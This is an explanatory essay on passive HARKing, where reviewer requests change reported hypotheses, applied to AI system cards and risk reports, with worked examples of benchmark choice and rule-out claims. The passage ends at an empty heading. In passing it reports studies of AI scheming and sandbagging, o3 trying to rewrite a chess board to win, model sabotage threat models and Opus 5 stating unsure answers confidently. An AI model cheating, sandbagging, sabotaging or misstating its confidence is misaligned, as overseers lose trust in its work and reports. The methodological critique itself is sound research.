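# Passive HARKing in AI evaluation reports: when a reviewer's request changes the reported hypothesis

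## What is passive HARKing?

HARKing is short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher who HARKs looks at a study's results, finds a hypothesis that fits them, and writes the report as though that hypothesis had come first. The social psychologist Norbert Kerr named the practice in 1998. In passive HARKing, researchers change the hypothesis because someone who reviewed their report asked them to, usually a journal editor or a peer reviewer (an expert who assesses a manuscript for the journal). Most of the writing on the subject concerns psychology and management research, but the same conditions can also arise in AI evaluation, where developers and the outside bodies that test their models comment on each other's drafts once the results are in.

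### Hypotheses before and after the results

A hypothesis is a statement that a study could support or contradict, for instance that a certain drug lowers blood pressure. Researchers state an a priori hypothesis before they know the results and form a post hoc hypothesis afterwards. The same sentence could express either, so a reader cannot tell from the wording which it is.

Bosco, Aguinis and colleagues (2016), in *HARKing's Threat to Organizational Research*, illustrate this with two imaginary researchers. Penny Predictor expects that openness to experience, a personality trait, is related to whether employees leave their jobs, and her test finds that it is. Annie Accommodator tests a different trait, extraversion, and her prediction holds too. She then notices in her data that openness also predicts who leaves, so she writes a hypothesis about openness and a theoretical rationale for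 it. The two papers could now contain the same hypothesis word for word.

Researchers form post hoc hypotheses all the time, and Annie has done nothing wrong by forming one. The problem would be letting her readers think she had it all along. In *HARKing*, Kerr (1998) defines the practice as presenting a post hoc hypothesis, one "based on or informed by one's results", as if it were a priori.

The most detailed analysis of the different types of HARKing is *When Does HARKing Hurt?* by the psychologist Mark Rubin (2017), which uses an invented study of prejudice as an example. A researcher expects that expressing prejudice raises people's self-esteem (Hypothesis A). She randomly assigns participants to describe either their negative or their positive feelings about immigrants, then measures their self-esteem at that moment. Contrary to her prediction, the participants who described negative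 feelings have significantly lower self-esteem. She then writes Hypothesis B, that expressing prejudice lowers self-esteem, presents it in her introduction as her prediction, and deletes every mention of Hypothesis A. All the numbers in her paper are correct, but her readers will wrongly believe that she predicted the effect she found.

Writers on HARKing often compare it to the Texas sharpshooter story. In Rubin's telling, a man fires at a target on a barn wall and misses. He then rubs out the target and draws a new one around the bullet hole, which would make him look like a good shot wherever the bullet had landed. The hole stands for the evidence, the erased target for the failed hypothesis, and the new target for the post hoc hypothesis.

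### The forms it takes

Rubin sorts undisclosed HARKing into three forms: constructing a hypothesis, retrieving one, and suppressing one.

Constructing means building a new hypothesis from the results. Kerr called this "pure HARKing", and it is what most people mean by HARKing. FORRT's *HARKing* glossary entry gives an everyday example in which a researcher analyses several subgroups of participants, finds an effect in one, and writes an introduction with a "hypothesis" to match.

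Retrieving means searching the literature after the results are known and adopting a hypothesis that someone else proposed. The prejudice researcher might discover that another author proposed Hypothesis B decades ago, and then present her study as a test of that author's idea. In the sharpshooter analogy, the shooter finds that his bullet hit an old target that someone else had painted on the barn. Rubin regards this form as no threat to science because the shooter did not draw the target to fit the hole, though he concedes that researchers may retrieve only the old hypotheses that their results support.

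Suppressing means leaving out an a priori hypothesis, most likely because the results did not support it. Authors who tested five predictions and report only the three that held have HARKed in this sense, even if they add no new hypothesis and every sentence in their paper is true. Kerr's one-line definition covers only adding hypotheses, but Rubin credits him with identifying this form too, under the name "suppressing loser hypotheses".

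The forms combine easily. The prejudice researcher suppressed Hypothesis A and constructed Hypothesis B in the same revision.

### Two neighbouring practices

People often mention HARKing together with p-hacking, which is the use of undisclosed freedom in data analysis to obtain a statistically significant result (one that passes the conventional threshold for not dismissing it as chance). A researcher might drop some participants after seeing how that changes the result, or keep collecting data until the result is significant. A p-hacker adjusts the data or analysis until the result supports the original hypothesis, whereas HARKing changes the hypothesis to fit the result.

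Definitions of HARKing vary. Murphy and Aguinis (2017), in *HARKing*, count "cherry-picking" as a form of it. In their example, a researcher who wants to know whether self-esteem is related to commitment to one's organisation has three measures of each, and discusses only the largest of the nine correlations. The research question never changes, so by Kerr's definition the case is closer to p-hacking. What they call "question trolling" fits his definition much better, because the researcher searches through many different variables for a striking relation and then writes the hypothesis around it.

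In *Our Editors Must Practice Research Integrity*, Paul Spector tells journal editors to watch for reviewers who suggest that authors change their hypotheses, and for reviewers who suggest additional analyses in the hope of getting a statistically significant result.

The other practice close to passive HARKing is disclosing a post hoc hypothesis. If Annie writes that she did not expect the finding about openness, and that it suggests a hypothesis worth testing, she has not misreported anything. Murphy and Aguinis list this practice as "THARKing", with the T for "transparently". They cite an argument by the management scholars John Hollenbeck and Patrick Wright that it is ethical and probably beneficial, especially when an independent study can then test the new idea. The label is a little unfortunate because it names an honest practice after a misleading one. In this report, "HARKing" without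 the T always means the undisclosed kind.

Readers can check the order of events if the researchers preregistered the study, which means they made a dated record of their hypotheses and analysis plans before they knew the results. As Rubin points out, researchers who preregister can still run unplanned tests and propose new hypotheses, but they do so openly, and readers can adjust their confidence accordingly. Without such a record, readers mostly have to take the researchers' word for what came first.

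### Active and passive HARKing

Rubin calls HARKing active when researchers do it before submitting their report, and passive when they do it in response to requests from editors and reviewers.

Kerr coined the term "HARKing", but this pair of names comes from Rubin's 2017 paper, where he introduces them in a short discussion of ethics near the end. Rubin cites ten works for the claim that editors and reviewers make such requests, including a survey by Kerr and Harris that was reported in Kerr's 1998 article. Kerr also thought that editors and reviewers who accepted HARKing were "greasing the slippery slope" towards worse practices (quoted in Rubin, 2022, *The Costs of HARKing*). HARKing is passive only if an editor or reviewer requests it, however, and accepting a HARKed paper does not count. A year before Rubin named passive HARKing, Bosco and colleagues wrote that reviewers are often the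 ones who suggest adding hypotheses after the fact.

Rubin counts several kinds of reviewer request: to change a hypothesis, to add one, to suppress a null finding (a result that shows no detectable effect) along with its hypothesis, or to "reframe" or "refocus" the article's story. Suppose the prejudice researcher had honestly submitted a draft with Hypothesis A and the result that contradicted it. One reviewer might tell her that theory obviously predicts a fall in self-esteem and that she should say so in her introduction. Another might notice a difference between men and women in her tables and ask for a hypothesis about it. A third might find the paper cluttered and advise her to cut a second measure that showed no effect. The editor might think the paper would read better as a study of guilt.

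Requests to reframe are the hardest to recognise because they tend to look like advice about writing. In *Where is my theoretical framework?*, Weiss, Doden and colleagues (2026) reconstruct a typical one from their own experience as authors. The reviewer says that the manuscript would be considerably stronger if it drew on a different theory, and that the authors might consider reframing their arguments to fit. In a second example, the reviewer proposes renaming one of the variables throughout the paper. Neither comment mentions a hypothesis. One researcher they interviewed had never thought of the theory a reviewer proposed, but adopted it because "it kind of fit and I didn't want to risk rejection".

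Weiss and colleagues call this TARKing, theorizing after results are known, and they describe HARKing as something that usually happens before peer review. That doesn't quite fit Rubin's usage, which allows for HARKing both before and after submission. The two practices can overlap. If a new theory brings a new hypothesis with it, the authors have HARKed as well. If it changes only the reason for the original hypothesis, readers are misled about why the authors expected the result, but not about what they expected.

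The term *reframing request* covers any request, made after the results are known, to change what the authors report having tested, expected or concluded. Such requests are not improper in themselves. For example, a reviewer might ask authors to tone down an inflated conclusion, which they can do without changing their hypotheses.

### Telling passive HARKing from ordinary revision

Together, Kerr's definition and Rubin's distinction give a test with two conditions. First, someone other than the authors asked for the change after the results were known, and the reader is not told. Second, the change either replaces an a priori hypothesis with a post hoc one or removes an a priori hypothesis from view. The test does not depend on the authors' intentions, since they may believe, perhaps correctly, that the reviewer's hypothesis is better than their own.

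Many revisions meet only one of the two conditions. If a reviewer proposes a hypothesis and the authors add it under an exploratory heading, noting that it arose in review, it is a disclosed post hoc hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues want papers to routinely include a similar disclosure, a paragraph stating what theory and framing the authors changed during peer review and why. If the authors drop a failed prediction before submission because they guess that reviewers dislike null results, that is active HARKing, since no reviewer asked for the change.

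Other changes prompted by a reviewer are not HARKing. When a reviewer suggests a hypothesis and the authors run a new experiment to test it, the hypothesis precedes the new results, so the authors can call it a priori for that experiment but not for the old one. A reviewer who notices that a draft omits a preregistered hypothesis and asks the authors to restore it is undoing HARKing.

The reviewer who asks for a change has normally read the earlier version, so passive HARKing does not deceive them in the way that active HARKing can. This is roughly why Rubin thinks passive HARKing is likely to be the more ethical of the two, other things being equal. It can still deceive readers of the published version, just as active HARKing can.

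Informal feedback before submission is a borderline case. *HARKing can be good for science*, a later paper on management research, credits the idea of passive HARKing to Rubin but extends it to friendly colleagues who read a draft before it is submitted. Acting on their suggestions would be active HARKing under Rubin's wording, because nothing has been submitted yet, but it is passive under the two-condition test, because somebody else asked for the change. The difference is small for a journal article. It matters more for documents with no journal or formal submission date, where the only workable question is who asked for the change and what they already knew about the results.

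## What counts as a hypothesis in an AI evaluation report?

Many AI evaluation reports contain no sentence that begins "We hypothesise". Their authors still make claims that test results could contradict, but they spread them over several parts of the document and often don't say when they settled on each one. A reader who wants to know whether a reviewer's request changed the hypothesis must first work out what the hypothesis was.

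### The main documents

When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card that describes what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and what safeguards the developer applies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it covers all its models at once and argues how much risk they pose. OpenAI used the name "model card" for gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and modify, because other people would build their own systems around it.

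*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that it avoids the older term "safety case" because it estimates how large the risk is rather than arguing that the risk is below a level fixed in advance. This makes the a priori hypothesis harder to identify. People writing a safety case know from the start what they have to show, whereas a risk report's conclusion can change during drafting.

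Outside bodies write the other two kinds of document. In an external evaluation, they test a model or company and report what they found. In an audit, they check a developer's conduct against a standard or the developer's own promises, and the standard takes the place of a hypothesis. A single document can mix these kinds. For example, the Opus 5 card, which Anthropic published, includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so it is less obvious who framed those findings.

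### The parts that do a hypothesis's work

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people seeking such weapons. Anthropic now says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Someone who applied the old wording to the same evidence might well conclude that the models had crossed the threshold.

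The threshold yields a prediction only when someone makes a claim about a particular model. The usual one is a rule-out claim, that the model has not reached the threshold. Anthropic makes this claim about Opus 5 and CB-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after OpenAI staff trained it further to make it more dangerous. Developers cannot always make such a claim. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model would help weapon-makers enough to require the company's stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so Anthropic released the model with those safeguards.

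Unlike a psychologist, who usually hopes to find an effect, a developer making a rule-out claim hopes to find none, so a weak test works in the developer's favour.

The rule-out claim rests on a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. OpenAI assumed a technically skilled attacker with a large computing budget, good training infrastructure and the ability to collect specialist data. Danger would have been easier to rule out for a poorer or less skilled attacker, who would have got less out of gpt-oss-120b. A threat model can also cover the AI system itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes how a model might sabotage the company's work and then argues through numbered claims, starting with what to expect given experience of earlier models. These claims look a lot like a list of hypotheses, though their order on the page doesn't show when anyone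 formed them.

Report writers must also choose which benchmark is decisive. OpenAI's models all scored above the average human baseline of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, but they all scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures. The rule-out claim looks much stronger if ProtocolQA is the decisive test. An external reviewer asked OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, and OpenAI declined.

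The choice of expert baseline can matter just as much. On a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Whether the models "outperformed experts" depends on which score OpenAI chose as the baseline and when it made that choice.

Anthropic handled a similar choice well in the Opus 5 card. One test asked the model to predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones, which 57 human specialists had also attempted. Anthropic had two bars for notable capability, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the top human score. When it then found that two other metrics separated recent models better, it reported those too, explained why, and kept the bars on the original metrics.

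The last part is a prediction of what would be observed if a model were dangerous. Anthropic writes that if Opus 5 were a bigger jump in AI research ability than its test scores suggest, "we would expect to observe more signs of internal adoption" among its own staff. This comes close to a textbook hypothesis because it specifies an observation that would count against the company's conclusion. But Anthropic already had the usage figures when it published the sentence, and the wording does not show whether it formed the expectation before seeing them.

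Developers sometimes base a conclusion on evidence for which they set no threshold. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 less capable in biology, partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17, unranked, and the other delivered none. The difference is striking and Anthropic reports it openly, but it set no threshold for this experiment as it had for the automated tests.

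Benchmarks can also stop being useful. Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability in AI research, because a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed that research up. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two, so the company now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on measures of how fast its research is moving. Anthropic's August risk report, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), expresses less confidence than earlier ones for the same reason. These replacements can be weak evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that a survey in the February risk report gave little evidence about the overall risk, citing its sample size and framing among other problems. Evidence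 of this kind also leaves more room for reframing, because there may be no score that everybody agreed beforehand would count as failure.

### When a change becomes post hoc

In outline, an evaluation team plans the tests, runs them, drafts the report, sends it for review, revises it and publishes it. Until the tests produce results, changing a threshold, threat model or baseline is part of designing the evaluation. A change is post hoc once the person who proposes or makes it knows the relevant results. Changes requested by an external reviewer who has received a full draft are therefore nearly always post hoc. The exception, as in journals, is a request that leads to a new test.

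The steps overlap in practice. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, so staff may know some results while they are still planning other tests. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with one downloadable model, DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to be dangerous generally did better than DeepSeek's model. After two stronger downloadable models came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance what downloadable models could do in biology. The new comparison set was post hoc, because OpenAI chose it after SecureBio's result, but the update was sensible and OpenAI tells readers about it.

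The late stage of Anthropic's pilot report lasted more than nine weeks, from the evidence cutoff on 20 August to the final text on 26 October (Anthropic, 2025). Any change to the threat models in that period came after the evidence had been gathered. Bowman and colleagues say they revised those models substantially as a result of drafting and working with two review teams, one of them from METR.

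A report's claims can also change after publication. Three days after releasing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that certain passages concerned only risks from failures similar to those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" to match the original wording of an earlier commitment. Both changes narrow a claim, and each appears in a changelog at the front of its document.

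### The two directions of request

An external reviewer may ask an AI developer to reframe the developer's evaluation report, or a developer or government may ask an external evaluator to reframe the evaluator's report. Both arrangements differ somewhat from journal review.

| | Journal review | External reviewer asks developer | Developer or government asks external evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
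| Who holds the data? | The authors | The developer, which decides what the reviewer sees | The evaluator has its own results, but the developer usually controls access to the model |
| Who can block publication? | The editor | The developer | It depends on the agreement between them |
| Who gains from the framing? | Authors and journal, from a striking result | The developer, from a low estimate of risk | The developer, from a low estimate of risk; a government's interests vary |

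Journal authors often give in to reviewers because the editor can reject the paper, whereas a developer can publish its report without an editor's approval. OpenAI acted on only half of the 22 recommendations it received from outside experts, and Bowman and colleagues say that they do not endorse every concern their reviewers raised. A reviewer can still disagree in public, as METR did when it wrote that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusions. Passive HARKing should therefore be less likely than in a journal, at least if the developer cares more about its own judgement than about an endorsement.

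But the developer controls the data. OpenAI's reviewers had an early draft, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session with the authors. METR saw more evidence than Anthropic's pilot report contained, but only what Anthropic gave it. A reviewer in this position could suggest a new threat model as an honest guess, without knowing that the developer already has results that fit it, and the developer would still be HARKing.

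When an external evaluator is asked to change a report, the request may come from the developer whose model was tested. This is a little like letting a drug company referee an independent trial of its own drug. The developer's formal powers range from checking the report for secrets to vetoing it, and even without a veto, the developer may decide whether the evaluator can test its next model. A government that pays for an evaluation can have similar leverage, though it might prefer a more alarming conclusion to help pass a law or a less alarming one to attract AI companies.

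### Testing without a hypothesis

Machine learning researchers were discussing HARKing before most of these documents existed. In *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019), Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues described graduate students trying one modification after another until a model's score improves, and somebody then coming up with an explanation. The practice is known as "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The paper is an argument by insiders and does not measure how common the practice was. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) extends the charge to researchers who choose their metric or dataset after seeing the results. This is close to choosing a decisive benchmark late, although some of it is p-hacking rather than HARKing by Kerr's narrower definition.

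*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, brought this criticism to AI safety research. It reviewed studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and compared them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes without asking how often the animals would produce the same signs by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. A duller hypothesis, that Nim signed more or less at random until he got his food, fitted the evidence well.

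Summerfield and colleagues think that many scheming studies also fail to test the dull hypothesis. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, as one would expect if models simply follow instructions. In another, models played chess against a strong program, and the researchers counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to cheat, though they might just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept that study's stronger finding, that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They also praise an Anthropic experiment that compared two conditions differing only in whether the model had reason to expect retraining.

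Their criticism applies to some parts of a system card more than others. The RNA test had a human comparison group and explicit thresholds, which is more than many psychology experiments have. The criticism fits better where testers look through a model's behaviour for anything worrying.

Exploring in this way is legitimate, and probably necessary, since nobody can write a hypothesis about a danger they have not thought of. *Position* (2024), a paper on empirical machine learning, argues that the field needs both exploratory work, which generates hypotheses, and confirmatory work, which tests them. It objects that people read most of the exploratory work as confirmatory. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that presenting an exploratory finding as confirmatory causes overconfidence, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. A report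 can mark a finding as exploratory quite informally. For example, Anthropic writes that it found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, which at least suggests that the company had not predicted this.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that early, less rigorous reports are sometimes worth publishing, because models change every few months and a full set of controls could take too long. But they think the field favours speed too much, and they doubt that labelling these reports as less rigorous is enough. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, warned readers that one of its notes was less rigorous than a published paper, but people still cited it widely. Some researchers would reply that a single case is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. That is reasonable, but a single case does not show how often the behaviour occurs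 or what causes it.

The lack of a stated hypothesis also makes HARKing hard to prove. *Publication Bias* (2021), a study of software engineering experiments, treats statistical tests without a stated hypothesis as a warning sign but not as proof. In AI evaluation, HARKing is hardest to prove for the parts that first appear in a private draft. Readers can compare the old and new wording of Anthropic's weapons threshold because both are public, but they can't make that comparison if a reviewer persuades a developer to replace a threat model that only the two of them have seen.

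## How does a hypothesis changed after the results mislead readers?

Readers trust a hypothesis more when it has passed a test that could have contradicted it. If the authors chose the hypothesis because it fitted the results, that study could not have contradicted it. How much this matters depends mostly on what else the authors tested but did not report.

### One reported test out of many

Suppose a researcher runs n independent tests in a situation where there is nothing to find, and each test has probability a of producing a false positive, an apparent effect that is really chance. A single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − a, and all n avoid one with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore

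1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

At the conventional significance level of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% for one test, 23% for five and 64% for twenty, if the tests are independent and there are no real effects. Rubin uses the case of twenty tests when he discusses suppressed hypotheses. A researcher who reports the one hypothesis that worked and leaves out the other nineteen leads readers to think the risk of a false positive was only 5%.

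The risk of a false positive is the same whether the author or a reviewer chooses which result to emphasize. If a reviewer reads all twenty results and advises the author to concentrate on the interesting one, the risk is still 64%, and readers still believe it is 5%.

### False reassurance

For a rule-out claim, the serious error is to reassure people about a dangerous model. The formula still works, but *a* must now be the probability that a test misses a real danger.

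In an invented example, a developer compares its model with an expert baseline on a benchmark of weapons-related skills. A dangerous model scores below the baseline with probability 0.2, and a safe model does so with probability 0.9. Before testing, the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe.

If the developer names one benchmark in advance, 20 of the dangerous models fall below the baseline (100 × 0.2), and so do 810 of the safe ones (900 × 0.9). The developer makes a rule-out claim about all 830 and is wrong about 20 of them, or 2.4%.

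Now suppose the developer runs four independent benchmarks and can choose the decisive one after seeing the results. The evaluation then catches a dangerous model only if the model exceeds all four baselines, which happens with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the other 59% of dangerous models pass. A safe model exceeds all four with probability 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand, so almost every safe model passes too.

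| | One benchmark, named in advance | Any of four, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models ruled safe (out of 100) | 20 | 59 |
| Safe models ruled safe (out of 900) | 810 | 900 |
| Share of rule-out claims that are wrong | 2.4% | 6.2% |

A reader who thinks the developer named its benchmark in advance will still believe the 2.4% figure, while one who knew that the developer chose it after seeing the results could work out the 6.2% figure.

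The 6.2% is an average over two groups of rule-out claims. In 830 cases, the developer got the result it wanted on the first benchmark and had no reason to switch. The other 129 claims exist only because the model exceeded the first baseline and the developer then moved to another benchmark. Of those 129 models, 39 (30%) are dangerous. These are the reports in which the hypothesis changed, and their readers also believe the probability of danger is 2.4%. For a model that exceeds three of the baselines and falls below the fourth, that probability is about 93%.

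Choosing the benchmark after seeing the results also clears 90 safe models that a single benchmark would have wrongly flagged. The developer might think this benefit is worth the extra risk, but readers can't judge that if they don't know the benchmark was chosen afterwards.

Real benchmarks are rarely independent, since a generally more capable model tends to do better on all of them. If the four always agreed, choosing among them would make no difference and the figure would stay at 2.4%. If they all agreed for half the models and were independent for the rest, it would be about 4.4%. In the worst case, each benchmark would miss different dangerous models, so that none fell below more than one baseline. Up to 80 of the 100 dangerous models could then get through, and the figure would be 8.2%. Choosing afterwards only matters when benchmarks disagree, as OpenAI's virology questions and ProtocolQA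 did.

Rubin would probably call the developer in this example a p-hacker. In his view, a sharpshooter who repaints his target but still claims to be a good shot has only selected a favourable result. HARKing requires him to change the claim too, and the developer's overall claim, that the model is not dangerous, does not change. But the developer has replaced a narrower prediction in the report, that a dangerous model would exceed the baseline on a particular benchmark. If a reviewer then supplies a new threat model that makes the replacement look like the obvious test all along, and the developer adopts it without telling readers, the case is also HARKing by Rubin's definition, though the label does not affect the probabilities.

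### Changing the measure and changing the question

In *HARKing*, Murphy and Aguinis used simulations to estimate how much this kind of choosing distorts a research literature. Each simulated researcher who chose this way reported the largest of two to ten correlations, based on samples of 100 to 280 people. The true correlation averaged 0.20. They varied the share of such researchers from 20% to 80% and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

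In the cherry-picking version, the correlations differed only by chance. The average reported correlation rose to as much as 0.316 when samples were of 100, there were ten correlations to choose from and 80% of researchers cherry-picked. With samples of 280, it fell to 0.269. In the question-trolling version, where some relations were truly stronger than others, the worst average was 0.417, and larger samples lowered it only to 0.409.

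Murphy and Aguinis conclude that cherry-picking is unlikely to distort a literature much, and that question trolling does so mainly when it is common and researchers have many varied results to choose from. If no more than 40% of researchers did it, correlations were rarely inflated by as much as 0.10. They add that 0.10 is a lot in a field where the average correlation is 0.16.

These averages include the honest researchers. That is right for a literature, but someone reading a single report wants to know what happens when its authors chose what to report after seeing the results. In the worst cases, with the honest researchers excluded, a cherry-picker reports a correlation of about 0.35 and a question troller reports about 0.47. The second figure exaggerates the error because Murphy and Aguinis compare it with the average true correlation, not with the true value of the relation that the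 researcher picked, and a relation that comes out strongest of ten often really is stronger than most. For the same reason, larger samples don't reduce the measured error.

We can infer little about AI evaluations from the sizes, but the distinction is useful. Choosing among four benchmarks for the same skill resembles cherry-picking, while adopting a new threat model resembles question trolling. The claim reported under the new threat model may be true, for example that the AI model is of little use to an attacker with no laboratory training. Readers are misled if they take it as the answer to the developer's original question, which was about trained attackers and had a less reassuring answer.

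### Does the order of events matter?

Many philosophers would say that all this misplaces the blame, because when a hypothesis was proposed has no bearing on whether the evidence supports it. The argument is old. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018).

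In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), the philosopher John Worrall denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. His criterion is use novelty, which means that evidence fully supports a hypothesis only if nobody needed that evidence to construct it. For example, astronomers before Copernicus already knew that planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. Worrall still counts this as strong support for Copernicus's theory, because the apparent backward motion follows directly from the idea that we watch the other planets from a moving one. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add special assumptions to get the same result.

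On this view, evidence used to build a hypothesis can still give it some support. When light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits, it makes a pattern of bright and dark fringes, from which physicists can calculate the light's wavelength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall thinks the fringes support the wave theory with that wavelength filled in, but only if the wave theory itself has independent support. Similarly, a low score on a benchmark chosen after the results supports the rule-out claim only if there is some reason other than that score to think the benchmark separates dangerous models from safe ones.

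A benchmark that a reviewer proposed without seeing any scores would satisfy use novelty. But the developer might accept such proposals when the model's score is low and decline them when it is high. The set of accepted proposals would then depend on the results, even though no individual proposal did.

The order of prediction and results does seem to matter in one situation. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another person predicts all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's last prediction far more, because she evidently has a reliable method. The philosopher Marc Lange replied that the difference largely disappears if the 99 results alternate between tails and heads, since anyone can then see the pattern.

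Developers are in a similar position when they ask readers to trust their judgement, as Anthropic increasingly does on AI research ability. A record of correct predictions would be good evidence that their judgement is sound. If the developer rewrote some of the predictions after seeing the results, the record would look better than it should, even if every rewritten prediction was true. Readers don't need the record when the reasoning is as plain as in Lange's example of the alternating coin.

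### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges a hypothesis by how severely it was tested rather than by where it came from. In her account, a test is severe to the extent that a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it. Her example is somebody who calculates a class's average exam score and then "hypothesises" that the average is that number. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false. Mayo contrasts this with a study that looked for correlations between many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and later traits such as nail-biting. It found some high correlations, but it made so many comparisons that a few were likely to turn up by chance.

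Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober object that Mayo defines severity differently in these two examples, and she replies that both definitions express a single idea. For a rule-out claim, at least, the test has to include the search for a suitable benchmark. In the invented example, one benchmark named in advance catches 80% of dangerous models, but a free choice among four catches 41%. Even if the printed score is the same, the claim has passed a much weaker test in the second case.

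Choosing a benchmark after seeing the results does little damage if the test is still severe. Suppose a dangerous model fell below each baseline only 1% of the time. Letting the developer choose among four benchmarks would then raise the share of mistaken rule-out claims from about 0.1% to about 0.4%. The error more than triples, but many readers could accept a rate that low.

Mayo even defends some decisions to throw out an unwelcome result. During the 1919 solar eclipse, astronomers tested Einstein's general theory of relativity by measuring how far the Sun bent starlight. They discarded one of the three sets of results, which seemed to refute the theory, because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. A developer might similarly drop a benchmark after a reviewer finds mistakes in the answer key. This is legitimate if the evidence of the mistakes doesn't depend on the model's score, but it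 deserves some suspicion if nobody checked the answer key until the model beat the experts.

### When HARKing might be harmless

In his 2017 paper, Rubin used both ideas to work out when HARKing does no harm. He argues that constructing a hypothesis from the results is less risky if the tests were severe and the hypothesis is simple and consistent with what researchers already knew. He imagines two people who know that a coin is biased but not which way. One tosses it three times, gets two tails and wrongly decides that it favours tails. The other tosses it 100 times, gets 66 heads and rightly decides that it favours heads. Both formed their hypotheses after seeing the results, but the second had much better evidence.

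By the same reasoning, a post hoc threat model would be fairly safe to rely on if it rested on a large, careful set of tests and fitted what biosecurity experts already believed. It would be less safe if it had to be oddly specific to fit the scores, for instance if it covered only attackers who could do everything except the one task the AI model excelled at.

Rubin is stricter about suppressing a hypothesis. He considers this harmless only when the hypothesis is irrelevant to the report's conclusions and was poorly tested. A hypothesis about a benchmark that the developer originally chose as evidence of danger will almost never meet the first condition.

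Rubin uses the same condition to answer the calculation about twenty tests. He argues that the nineteen suppressed tests raise the error rate only if they bear on the same conclusion as the reported one. His 2022 paper gives the example of a study that compares mathematics scores by gender, age and social class. These are three separate questions, so the researcher needs no correction for asking all three. She would need one if a significant result on any of them were enough to support a single overall claim.

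A developer that can rule out danger when its model falls below any one of four baselines is in that situation, so Rubin's exemption doesn't cover it. The situation would be different if the developer required the model to stay below all four. Only 0.2⁴ of dangerous models, or 0.16%, would then pass, although about a third of safe models would fail too.

In another paper titled *HARKing*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni objects to the formula for a different reason. The formula gives the chance of a false positive when there is no effect, but readers want to know what share of the reported findings are false, which also depends on how many of the hypotheses were true to begin with. For negative findings, he uses the false omission rate, the share of them that miss a real effect. The 2.4% and 6.2% in the invented example are false omission rates, and they would be about 0.2% and 0.6% if only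 1% of models were dangerous.

Mohseni shows that HARKing cannot make findings less reliable if all the available hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, and that it can make them more reliable if researchers choose more plausible hypotheses after seeing the data, though he does not defend the practice. This does not contradict the benchmark example, because Mohseni's researcher chooses among separate hypotheses, each with its own test, whereas the four benchmarks all test the same hypothesis. The results the developer leaves out are therefore evidence about the claim it makes.

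### Are the costs overstated?

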